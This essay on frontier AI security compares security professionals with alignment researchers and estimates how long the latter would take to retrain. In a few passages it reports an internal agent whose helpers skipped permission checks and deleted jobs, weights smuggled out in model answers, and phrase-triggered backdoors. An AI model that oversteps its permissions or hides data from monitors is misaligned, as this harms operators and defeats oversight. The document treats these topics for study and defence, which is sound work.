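# Who can secure frontier AI: security professionals, alignment researchers and how far one can replace the other

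## What frontier AI security involves and who could do it

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI models, and of the code, data, hardware and staff around them, from unauthorised access, theft and tampering. Responsibility for it lies mostly with the frontier AI companies that train those models, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Security professionals, who protect or test computer systems for employers such as banks, software firms and intelligence agencies, are the obvious people to do the work. Alignment researchers, a much smaller group, study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals and how to detect when they do not. They also have reason to fear that people who would misuse a dangerous model could obtain it, and some of them could in principle move into security work.

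### Why model weights are worth stealing

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The US research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights deserve special protection because they are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, but needs to know the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

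Theft also ends the developer's control over a model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security* that a thief can undo this training, and the company can't monitor how the thief uses the model. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security specialists working on protection against the most capable states. A company also can't recall a copy once it has been stolen or leaked. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently.

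Attackers may also target algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. RAND extended its framework to cover them in a later report. They are harder to contain than weights because they are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Thiergart notes that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code, whereas terabytes of weights take time to move.

Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, through distillation, which involves asking the model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. That is evidence of demand for the models, but not of any plan to steal weights.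 Anthropic links distillation to theft, reasoning that every legitimate route a company closes off makes outright theft comparatively more attractive, according to a security blogger's summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from attacking out-of-date software to bribing an employee or storming the building, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The result was a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

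| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that might be | Some of what the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Individual criminals; skilled groups on a low-priority job | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
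| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Agencies able to run more than 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a team that finds unknown software flaws |
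| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first | Complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks |

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of attack those eight layers must withstand as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with budgets of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

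RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the upper end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. A claim that a company has reached SL2 is therefore fairly easy to check, but checking a claim about SL4 or SL5 takes a good deal of judgement.

### Where the companies stand

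Citing two people familiar with the matter, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

This is thin evidence by itself, but Anthropic's documents support the same conclusion. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its protections cover non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". They don't cover employees who have standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, because Anthropic counts those employees as sophisticated. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception for insiders, so on a strict reading Anthropic was not claiming SL3.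 By August, ai.rud.is reports, the company was also stating that no frontier developer, including itself, could keep out state attackers with novel exploits.

Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. If she and the newspaper are both right, the leaders have moved up by less than one level in eighteen months. In a smaller episode that fits this picture, the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026 (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). Controlling two staff accounts is far short of having access to the weights, but a patient attacker might well start with such accounts.

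### Seven families of work

RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, flawless software does not protect against a bribed engineer. A frontier AI company therefore needs people from several trades, and what an alignment researcher would have to learn depends heavily on the trade.

Corporate security covers offices, staff and hiring. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas to lead it in August 2025, after he had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Job applicants can be a threat, and Anthropic told the US stock-market regulator that people keep applying to it under false identities. A day's task might be to confirm that the engineer in a video interview is the person on the passport.

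Infrastructure security covers cloud accounts, networks, data centres and the identity systems that control who can log in to what. Most of the ten controls Anthropic lists for protecting its weights are of this kind. For instance, holders of powerful accounts must log in again every hour, and a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Someone working in this area might spend the day writing a rule that makes the cloud reject requests from outside the company's network, even when they come with a valid password or token.

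Security staff who work on detection, response and insider threat assume that an attacker has already broken in, or has worked at the company for years. Constantin describes Anthropic recruiting from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. On a typical day, an analyst might decide whether a large overnight transfer out of a training cluster is a researcher's backup or a theft in progress.

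Hardware and cryptography matter most near the top of the scale, because RAND's SL4 no longer relies on software alone at critical points. The main hope is confidential computing, where a chip decrypts data only inside itself, so even someone who controls the surrounding machine cannot read it. Today's AI chips fall short because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs leave physical attacks out of their threat models. A hardware engineer might test the protection by taking control of a host machine and trying to read the attached AI chip's memory.

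In penetration testing, or red-teaming, testers simulate an attack with permission and report how far they got. RAND calls for this from SL2 upwards, and at SL3 it calls for an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. One such task is to try to get a dummy file the size of a model's weights past the monitoring systems.

Security research and development means inventing and testing new protections rather than running existing ones. Much of SL5 still requires this kind of work. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material that a skilled attacker has hidden in training data, or whether an encrypted link between distant data centres can withstand attack by a state. If the link cannot, companies may have to move large volumes of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several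 locations. A researcher might measure how tightly a company can limit the flow of data out of its most protected machines before a training run stalls.

People who work on policy and standards turn all this into requirements that a company can adopt and an outsider can check. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Someone in this field might spend a day rewriting one of those controls so that an auditor can apply it to a data center full of AI chips.

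### The two groups, and two meanings of "AI security"

The certification body ISC2 put the world's security workforce at about 5.5 million in 2024. Nobody runs a comparable census of alignment researchers. The closest estimate is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which counts roughly 600 full-time technical staff, organisation by organisation, plus some 500 people in governance and other non-technical work. Its category, "technical AI safety", is a little wider than alignment research, and the field has probably grown since the count, which is more than a year old. If all 600 moved into security, that workforce would grow by about 0.01 per cent.

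The relevant pool is much smaller than five million. RAND found that even some senior security experts do not know about certain tools that well-funded states use, or presume that such tools cannot work. For SL4, it calls for a security team with direct experience of state attackers. Far fewer people are already working on the unsolved problems; the SL5 Task Force's technical track, for example, has about 100 members.

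Comparing the groups is harder because they use "AI security" to mean different things. Much of the security trade uses it for conventional cybersecurity with AI tools. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide for people who choose careers by their social impact, notes that many jobs with that title fit this description. It sets them aside as useful but less neglected, and uses the term for work to prevent catastrophe. That work includes protecting models from theft, verifying that countries keep to agreements on AI, and AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing harm even if it turns out to have bad goals. Frontier AI security as defined at the outset is narrower. It mostly excludes verifying those agreements but includes part of AI control, because an AI system with access to a company's computers can steal or sabotage much as an employee can.

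AI control already combines security and alignment work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag suspicious behaviour by AI agents inside the company, and AI control researchers read about 50 of the flagged cases a week, according to ai.rud.is. The same blog describes an incident that the monitors missed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, the agent started helpers that skipped their permission checks, and one helper deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the incident from the damage, and believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A security professional would recognise a familiar failure of access control and logging, while an alignment researcher would want to know what the agent was trying to do. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against such agents to overlap substantially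 with defences against states, so a company has some use for both kinds of training.

How useful alignment researchers would be in security depends on which kinds of security work they could do, how much retraining they would need, and whether their work would add to what gets done anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks most people will find it much easier to add some knowledge of AI to a security background than to build security skills from nothing, which counts against alignment researchers. Economists use the term displacement for when a person takes a post that someone else would have filled, and only the security work left after subtracting displacement is additional capacity. An alignment researcher who takes a job that would have gone to a former FBI agent may therefore add very little, while nearly all the work is additional if they solve a problem that nobody else was going to work on. Any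 alignment research that goes undone as a result has to be subtracted from that gain.

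## The skills that security jobs and alignment jobs require

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise for both security engineers and alignment researchers, so their adverts allow a comparison of the two jobs' requirements within a single company. Adverts are the most direct public evidence of what the companies are looking for, but they are an imperfect guide because employers list more than they insist on. Anthropic tells applicants for both kinds of job that strong candidates may lack some of the qualifications.

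### Security posts

Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) is a senior post on the team that protects the company's model weights and training data. Anthropic wants at least eight years of software engineering experience with deep security expertise, including experience leading complex security projects independently. Candidates must program well in Python or in a systems language such as Go, Rust or C++. They must also understand identity systems, cryptography, secrets management and the security features of Kubernetes.

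Suppose a researcher starts a training job that has to load a model's weights. The job runs on Kubernetes, software for running programs across a large cluster of machines, where thousands of other programs may also be running. An identity system has to establish which program is making the request and whether it may read the weights. The program proves its identity with a secret, such as a cryptographic key or a short-lived token, and someone has to design how the company issues and replaces those secrets and cancels them after a leak. Encryption keeps the weights unreadable on their way from storage, and digital signatures reveal whether anyone has altered them. Kubernetes also has its own controls, including roles that limit what each user can do, partitions within the cluster, and rules about which programs can exchange data. A mistake in any of these could let someone with a stolen password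 for a minor service reach the weights.

The engineer also has to protect Anthropic's software build process. Most modern programs include a lot of outside code, so an attacker can hide malicious code in a popular library and wait for companies to install it. Anthropic's defences against these supply-chain attacks include building software in isolated environments, checking outside code and keeping a signed record of each build. None of this requires knowing how to train a model, and Anthropic doesn't ask for machine learning experience, though it does ask for a passion for AI safety.

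OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers more layers, from firmware (the software built into a machine's components) up to cloud networks, and sets no minimum years of experience. The work includes securing the baseboard management controller, a small computer inside a server that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. An attacker who takes over that controller may be able to bypass every protection in the operating system. The work also includes encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a company saves during training. OpenAI wants expertise in cloud security and experience of securing data centres "from construction to multi-tenant use". Few people could have that experience without years in the trade, so the lack of a stated minimum probably doesn't open the job to many newcomers.

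Years of experience perhaps matter less for Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, the closest of these posts to security research and development. The Security Labs team runs risky projects that last weeks, and applicants should be comfortable with a success rate of around 30 per cent. In one project, the team runs real training jobs on an extremely isolated cluster to find out where the research breaks down. In another, it tries to prove cryptographically that a given output came from a particular model running particular code. A third involves clusters that the company destroys and rebuilds within hours, so that an intruder can't stay for long.

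Anthropic (2026) had asked for at least seven years' experience in a version of this advert last published on 7 July. The newer wording puts years of experience under what the company cares less about. In return, Anthropic wants strong programming plus real depth in at least one field that most software engineers never touch:

- firmware or hardware security
- applied cryptography, which means building working systems out of encryption, signatures and similar tools
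- the internals of kernels and hypervisors (a kernel is the core of an operating system, and a hypervisor runs several virtual computers on one physical machine)
- formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification
- reverse engineering and exploit development, or working out how a finished program operates and writing code to attack it
- high-assurance systems, such as those that pass data between classified and unclassified networks

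Some alignment researchers could meet this requirement straight away, because those who came from cryptography or formal verification already have one of the listed specialisms. Anthropic also wants people who choose their own problems, run experiments that may fail and write up the results clearly, all of which are ordinary research habits. A researcher who has only trained and tested language models has these habits but lacks a listed specialism. None of the three security adverts requires a security clearance, though Security Labs welcomes experience of working inside classified networks.

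### Alignment posts

In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical AI safety research. It gives no number of years. It says that candidates need no formal certifications or educational credentials, but further down the advert requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, as the security advert does. Comparing this post with the eight-year security post is a little unfair, because the security post is for senior people only, while the alignment post seems to cover a range of seniority, judging by its wider salary range.

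Alignment research at Anthropic consists of machine-learning experiments. A researcher might train a language model to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and measure how often the model succeeds. Other projects include building tools to test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and having AI systems debate each other. Anthropic conducts all interviews for the job in Python.

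OpenAI has more specific requirements for its *Researcher, Alignment Science* job. It wants hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models, and excellent engineering in Python and tools such as PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. It also wants mathematical rigour and experience of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, or of related research. It doesn't list security knowledge as a requirement. One of the team's projects trains models to give an answer and then confess to any corners they cut.

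Programming is the main skill the two sets of jobs share. Anthropic also counts experience with Kubernetes clusters in an alignment candidate's favour, but a researcher needs to know how to use Kubernetes to run an experiment on 500 machines, whereas a security engineer needs to know what someone with a stolen login could do to those machines.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* post combines security and alignment work. It asks for at least four years in AI red-teaming, security research, adversarial machine learning or a related safety field. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can make models fail by tampering with their inputs or training data. The team builds demonstrations of how AI systems could go badly wrong, turns them into repeatable tests, and attacks whole products to find out how they fail. OpenAI also expects fluency in modern machine learning,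 which a security researcher would need to have learned already. Their years in security would count in full, but neither company offers to count years of alignment research towards its infrastructure posts.

Some jobs with "AI security" in the title fall outside this comparison because they involve using AI for cybersecurity rather than protecting AI models. Anthropic's advert for an "AI Security Fellow", for example, opened by describing how useful its models have become for cybersecurity tasks. Someone doing that work would still learn things that help with protecting the models.

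| Post | Minimum experience | Main skills | Use for the other field's skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, staff security engineer | 8 years of software engineering | Identity, secrets, cryptography, Kubernetes security | No machine learning required |
| OpenAI, infrastructure security | None stated | Cloud platforms, data centres, containers, general security | No machine learning required |
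| Anthropic, Security Labs | None (7 years in the earlier version) | Strong programming and depth in one rare field | Knowledge of machine-learning infrastructure helps |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | "Significant", no number | Machine-learning experiments, some safety research | Kubernetes experience helps |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | None stated | Training and debugging large models, reinforcement learning, mathematics | No security required |
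| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | 4 years | Attacking and testing AI systems, machine learning | Security research counts towards the 4 years |

### How often companies want both

Six adverts are too few to show how common hybrid posts are. 80,000 Hours, which publishes career guides, also runs a job board that provides a larger sample. It tags each advert with the skills that matter most for the job, usually no more than three. An analysis of those tags covers 3,654 adverts in AI safety and security from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026.

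Of these adverts, 645 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Information security was the most common tag, on 314 adverts (48.7 per cent), ahead of software engineering on 253 and research on 239. Only 52 of the security adverts, about one in six, were also tagged for research skills.

That is fewer than the 116 of 645 adverts that would have both tags if the two were independent. Security and software engineering, by contrast, appear together on 129 adverts, close to the 123 expected by chance. 80,000 Hours gives each advert only a few tags, which lowers all such overlaps, but this should affect both pairs to a similar degree. More likely, security and research overlap so little because AI companies mostly hire security staff to build and run protections, and hire their researchers separately.

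Outside the companies, a larger share of security adverts also have the research tag. Across the whole job board, 192 of the 683 security adverts (28 per cent) had both tags, and at universities 32 of 45 did (71 per cent). Security openings outside the companies may therefore be more likely to suit an alignment researcher who wants to do security research, although the companies hold the systems that need protecting.

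These figures cover only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good, so they don't show that half of all hiring at AI companies is for security. The "research" tag covers much more than alignment research, and the "information security" tag doesn't distinguish a firmware specialist from someone who reviews cloud permissions. One advert may cover several hires, an employer may post the same job twice, and companies fill some jobs without advertising. The one-in-six ratio is probably more reliable than the raw counts, because repeat adverts would distort it only if companies repeated adverts for hybrid jobs more or less often than for other jobs.

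### What SL5 would add

The adverts mostly reflect what companies need at their present level of security, around SL3. Defending against the most capable states would require further skills, and the draft SL5 standard gives a good idea of which ones.

Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. An enclave could run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave, so that a thief who got past every other defense would still need an impractically long time to copy the model. The draft sets no figure for the limit. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take about six months, while thousands of words of text could still get out every second. The design requires people to build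 a limiter that no software can override and to work out how to do research within that limit.

Physical protection also requires specialists in TEMPEST, the US government's name for protection against spies with the equipment to reconstruct data from the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Thiergart and colleagues recommend radio-shielded rooms with specially conditioned power supplies. The racks that process the most sensitive models must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Most people who have built such rooms presumably learned how in government work.

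The most demanding requirements are for confidential computing on the AI chips themselves. Thiergart and colleagues describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which gives it an identity that nobody can forge.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature, and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs that record and sends it to whoever holds the data. This step, called remote attestation, lets the data holder confirm that the chip is genuine and is running approved software.
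4. The data holder sends the data in encrypted form. The chip blocks the surrounding computer from the relevant memory, decrypts the data and does the calculation.
5. The chip encrypts the result again before it lets the computer have access.

Even this would not stop what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which someone leaks data by combining operations that are each permitted. One remedy is for the firmware to accept only an approved sequence of operations. Few engineers could design that, because it requires understanding both the chip's firmware and the calculations involved in training a model. Chip makers also need to hear about such requirements before they finalise a design, which can be years before the chips arrive. The company would then have to test a sample of the chips and use techniques such as X-rays to inspect critical hardware for tampering.

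Screening outside data is one of the few parts of this work that resemble alignment research. Under the draft, a company would hold all incoming text, code, images, audio and other data in an isolated staging area. Automated detectors would check it for poisoned training data, jailbreaks and other inputs that could compromise a model, and people would review whatever was flagged. Reliable detection is still an unsolved problem, so Thiergart and colleagues want companies to pay for research into better detectors. Someone who already builds jailbreak tests on an alignment team would bring relevant experience to that research. Alignment researchers could also help with defences designed specifically for misaligned models, which the draft leaves for later versions.

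Alignment researchers also know which kinds of research an enclave would disrupt. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, needs direct access to the weights, so researchers would have to do it inside an enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there, yet interpretability researchers often work by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying something else. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest saving bandwidth by stripping out a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Alignment researchers read that reasoning for signs of deception, so the company would need to monitor it inside the enclave or make room for it in the data limit. A security engineer with no background in alignment could easily overlook this problem. The task force's technical track already includes AI researchers as well as security and hardware engineers.

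### The security mindset

One argument for moving alignment researchers into security is that they already have the security mindset, the hardest part of the job. The idea comes from *The Security Mindset*, a 2008 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Engineers normally think about how to make things work, while someone with a security mindset thinks about how to make them fail. Schneier's example is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

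Schneier suggested that it is much easier to teach people cryptography or software security than a security mindset, though he called this speculation. If he is right, and if alignment researchers already have that mindset, they lack only the knowledge that is easier to teach.

The second condition is hard to check, partly because people mean different things by "security mindset". In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the alignment problem, divided it into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" is imagining attacks and blocking them. "Deep security", which is rarer, is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Suppose a programmer fears that an attacker will read the file containing users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But the system can still recover the passwords, so an attacker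 may find a way to make it do so. The deeper solution is to store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. At login, the system hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file gets only hashes, which don't work as passwords.

People who think this way also worry about faults that seem harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, treats this worry as a further part of the mindset. Yudkowsky repeats a story about companies that sent automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, presumably assuming that any replies would go nowhere. Someone then registered the domain and began to receive the replies and the bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements.

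A designer could go on finding and patching faults forever, so finding them is not enough. According to *Security mindset*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, a secure design also needs an argument for why it is secure. That argument should rest on few assumptions, each of them very certain, and its conclusion should guarantee something useful. Together, these accounts suggest defining the security mindset as the habit of looking for ways an intelligent adversary could make a system fail, and of designing the system so that its safety depends on as few doubtful assumptions as possible.

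Alignment researchers arguably have this habit too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment, took up Schneier's idea in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. Yudkowsky applied it to a system that might improve itself overnight, unobserved. When a colleague doubted it could improve that fast, Yudkowsky replied that the design shouldn't depend on anyone's guess about speed. The system should pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked what happened, which would work whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. Adversarial thinking is now part of some researchers' jobs. They train models to defeat their own company's safeguards, and OpenAI's misalignment team treats misalignment as "an evolving adversary".

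But a field can discuss a skill at length without most of its members having it. Yudkowsky warned that many people may be unable to learn deep security, though he thought that those with the talent benefit greatly from training and practice. The easier half, questioning assumptions and thinking like an attacker, may not be distinctive either. *Understanding phishing discussions on Stack Overflow and Information Security Stack Exchange* found that software developers in these discussions did both. Developers who choose to discuss phishing are hardly typical, but if the habit is fairly common among programmers, it does little to distinguish alignment researchers.

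The best direct evidence on the security mindset comes from interviews with 21 security professionals who strongly identified as having it. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) divides the mindset into three parts that develop in different ways: monitoring for anything odd, investigating it to see whether it reveals a flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in its wider context. Because the study included only people who said they had the mindset, it can't show whether other people lack it or whether it makes anyone better at the job.

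The division is still useful because alignment researchers are likely to be weakest at evaluating. A careful researcher might notice that a training job has a password it doesn't need. To decide whether that is more urgent than out-of-date firmware on 2,000 servers, they would have to know how attackers get in and what they do next. Employers seem to value this kind of judgement. For Security Labs, Anthropic counts a background in attacking systems as an advantage when it comes with "calibrated intuitions for which threats actually matter". Alignment researchers have built their intuitions on AI models, which they can run thousands of times and often look inside, and they can do neither with a foreign intelligence service.

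How much the mindset matters also depends on the job. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to Yudkowsky's essay, a security expert suggests that a smart ordinary paranoid could perhaps protect a very simple system by looking up the usual defences and relying on well-tested software, but that a system so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices is a much more serious matter. Much of the work at SL2 and SL3 involves applying known measures, so experience with the tools probably matters more there than the mindset. At SL5, companies would have to invent some of the protections, so an alignment researcher who has the deeper skill could be valuable, though they would usually still need a colleague who knows the firmware.

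## How far alignment researchers can retrain for security

An alignment researcher has successfully moved into security only if they do useful work in a particular family of security jobs, soon enough to matter. Finishing a security course is not enough. In infrastructure security, a reasonable test might be whether, after a year, the researcher can review changes to the rules on who may read a model's weights without a senior engineer checking each review. In security research and development, it might be whether they have built or broken a protection and the company's security team has changed something as a result. The test should also account for supervision, because a newcomer who takes up half of an experienced colleague's week may well leave the team with less capacity than before.

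How quickly alignment researchers must become useful in security depends on when companies will need stronger protection. The SL5 Task Force is working towards data centres that meet SL5 by 2028. It expects companies to need the technology within one or two years, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a call for applicants to its AI safety research fellowship. On that schedule, a researcher who takes six months to become useful could help a lot, but one who takes three years would miss most of the work.

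### The asymmetry argument

80,000 Hours argues that security professionals can learn the AI they need faster than AI specialists can learn security. In its view, the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual, so people can teach it to themselves or learn it on the job, whereas the security problems are hard enough to keep a world-class engineer interested. Learning to think like an attacker also takes time and practice. 80,000 Hours believes the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to learn this, so AI organisations need to hire people who already think that way.

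Leaders in AI safety also tend to lack hands-on security experience. As 80,000 Hours points out, much early research on AI control, where alignment and security overlap, missed useful ideas from sandboxing, the established technique of running untrusted programs in isolation.

All this is expert judgement, and 80,000 Hours gives no measurements to support it. Some of the experts also help to run the field's training and funding. 80,000 Hours thanks Nitzan Shulman, head of cyber security at Heron, which helps security professionals move into AI, and Abbey Chaver of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Chaver's own review, *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, also gives priority to experienced security engineers, but it isn't really an independent second opinion because she is one of the experts 80,000 Hours thanks.

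Most security jobs appear to require little knowledge of AI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks for machine learning skills in its infrastructure security job adverts, and a stolen password works in much the same way whether it gives access to a model's weights or a bank's records.

Security research and development can take more than general knowledge of machine learning. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied an attacker who controls a server that answers customers' questions and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in its answers. A language model usually has several plausible options for the next word and picks one at random. The attacker can replace the random picks with ones that encode the weights, and the answers will still read normally. To catch this, a trusted computer can repeat the calculation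 with the same random numbers and check whether the model would have produced those words. The results don't always match even without an attack, because chips can round slightly differently from one run to the next, so Rinberg and colleagues had to work out how much variation to expect from an honest server. They tested their method on models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. A security engineer could learn all this, but a machine-learning researcher would already know more of it.

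How long it takes to learn security also depends on the job. The US military trains "Interactive On-Net Operators" to break into adversaries' computer systems. DefenseScoop reported that the training takes one to three years and costs $220,000 to $500,000 a person. *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the Navy and the Air Force require three years' service in return. A company that wants to keep out foreign intelligence agencies would like a few people with that experience, but most of its security staff don't need it. At the other extreme, a US government scheme got office workers through two basic security certificates in three months, though it didn't get them security jobs.

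Urgency is a reason against retraining only where retraining takes years. 80,000 Hours itself suggests that people early in their careers could enter the field by quickly becoming expert in one narrow subject, such as a particular way of verifying hardware, so it apparently doesn't think everyone needs a full security career first.

The comparison also favours security professionals because both people are heading for a security job, and the one who already works in security has less to learn. If the job were to find out why a model deceives its users, the alignment researcher would have the shorter route. 80,000 Hours is also describing what "most people" would find easier, whereas alignment researchers can already program and run experiments. The asymmetry is probably large for jobs in which AI is just one more thing to protect, and small or even reversed for jobs in which the protection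 depends on how models work.

AI tools may change how easily alignment researchers can retrain for security. 80,000 Hours notes Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. With such help, a newcomer might find flaws that once required a specialist with years of practice. The SL5 Task Force already wants its MATS fellows to be comfortable with highly automated coding. But models may also take over the simple tasks on which junior security staff used to learn, and it's hard to tell which effect will be larger. Someone will still have to decide which of a thousand reported flaws to fix first, and newcomers are likely to be worst at that.

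### Four kinds of researcher

Alignment researchers' backgrounds vary too much for an average retraining time to be useful, so the times below are rough estimates for four kinds of researcher. They are inferred from the job adverts and the entry requirements of training programmes, and they assume full-time work alongside experienced security staff. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

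Interpretability researchers know how to handle weights and run quick experiments, and they are used to looking for things that can't be seen in a model's behaviour. They usually know much less about networks, operating systems and login systems, so they would probably need two or three years to retrain for infrastructure security, about as long as any other good programmer.

Research on model tampering would suit alignment researchers better. An attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it sees a particular phrase, then writes insecure code. 80,000 Hours counts detecting such backdoors as useful security research, and an interpretability researcher could perhaps contribute to it within six to twelve months. They would still need a security colleague to work out how the poisoned data got in.

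Engineers who run training clusters can move into ordinary security jobs the fastest. They already know Linux, Kubernetes, storage and networking, and they know which security rules would halt research. Chaver lists people with deep experience in machine-learning infrastructure, along with experienced security engineers, among those the field most needs.

The cluster engineer lacks practice against an opponent. If a machine stops sending its logs, they will probably suspect a fault and restart it. A security engineer would also ask whether somebody had turned the logs off, and might copy the machine's memory before restarting it, because a restart can wipe the evidence. The cluster engineer might need six to twelve months to learn these habits and the details of identity systems and cryptography, and could then work in infrastructure security on the same kind of cluster. The SL5 Task Force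 counts infrastructure engineering towards the three years' experience it requires of MATS fellows, but it also wants them to have led work on security controls.

Among alignment researchers, those who study adversarial attacks seem closest to security, because they break systems and know how to set out an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. But the systems they break are models, and someone who wants to steal weights may never send the model a prompt. The thief may instead trick an administrator into revealing a password and then exploit a flaw in the cluster's software. MATS's *Systems Security* describes a track on protecting data centres, clusters and weights, which it distinguishes from work on jailbreaks and on making models robust.

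This researcher might therefore need one to two years to retrain for a conventional penetration-testing job. Testing AI products is much closer to what they already do. For example, they could probably learn to test whether a company's internal AI agent can be tricked into handing over passwords, and do it competently, within three to six months. OpenAI's misalignment research post already counts their kind of experience.

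How easily a theorist with a background in formal methods can retrain for security depends largely on whether they have verified a real program. Some have written proofs about software that a computer can check, while others have worked only on paper. Chaver thinks formal verification is a promising way to reach very high levels of security, and Anthropic's Security Labs team lists formal methods among the rare specialisms it wants.

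One suitable project might be verifying the device that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The theorist could prove that its software never lets through more than a set number of bytes per second. But an attacker might leak data through the timing of those bytes, and the proof would cover that only if the specification included timing. Knowing what to include takes some experience of real attacks. A theorist who has already verified software could be useful in this research within six to twelve months, but one who has written proofs only on paper might need two years or more.

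| Estimated time to useful work | Interpretability researcher | Training-cluster engineer | Researcher on adversarial attacks | Theorist who has verified software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure security | 2–3 years | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
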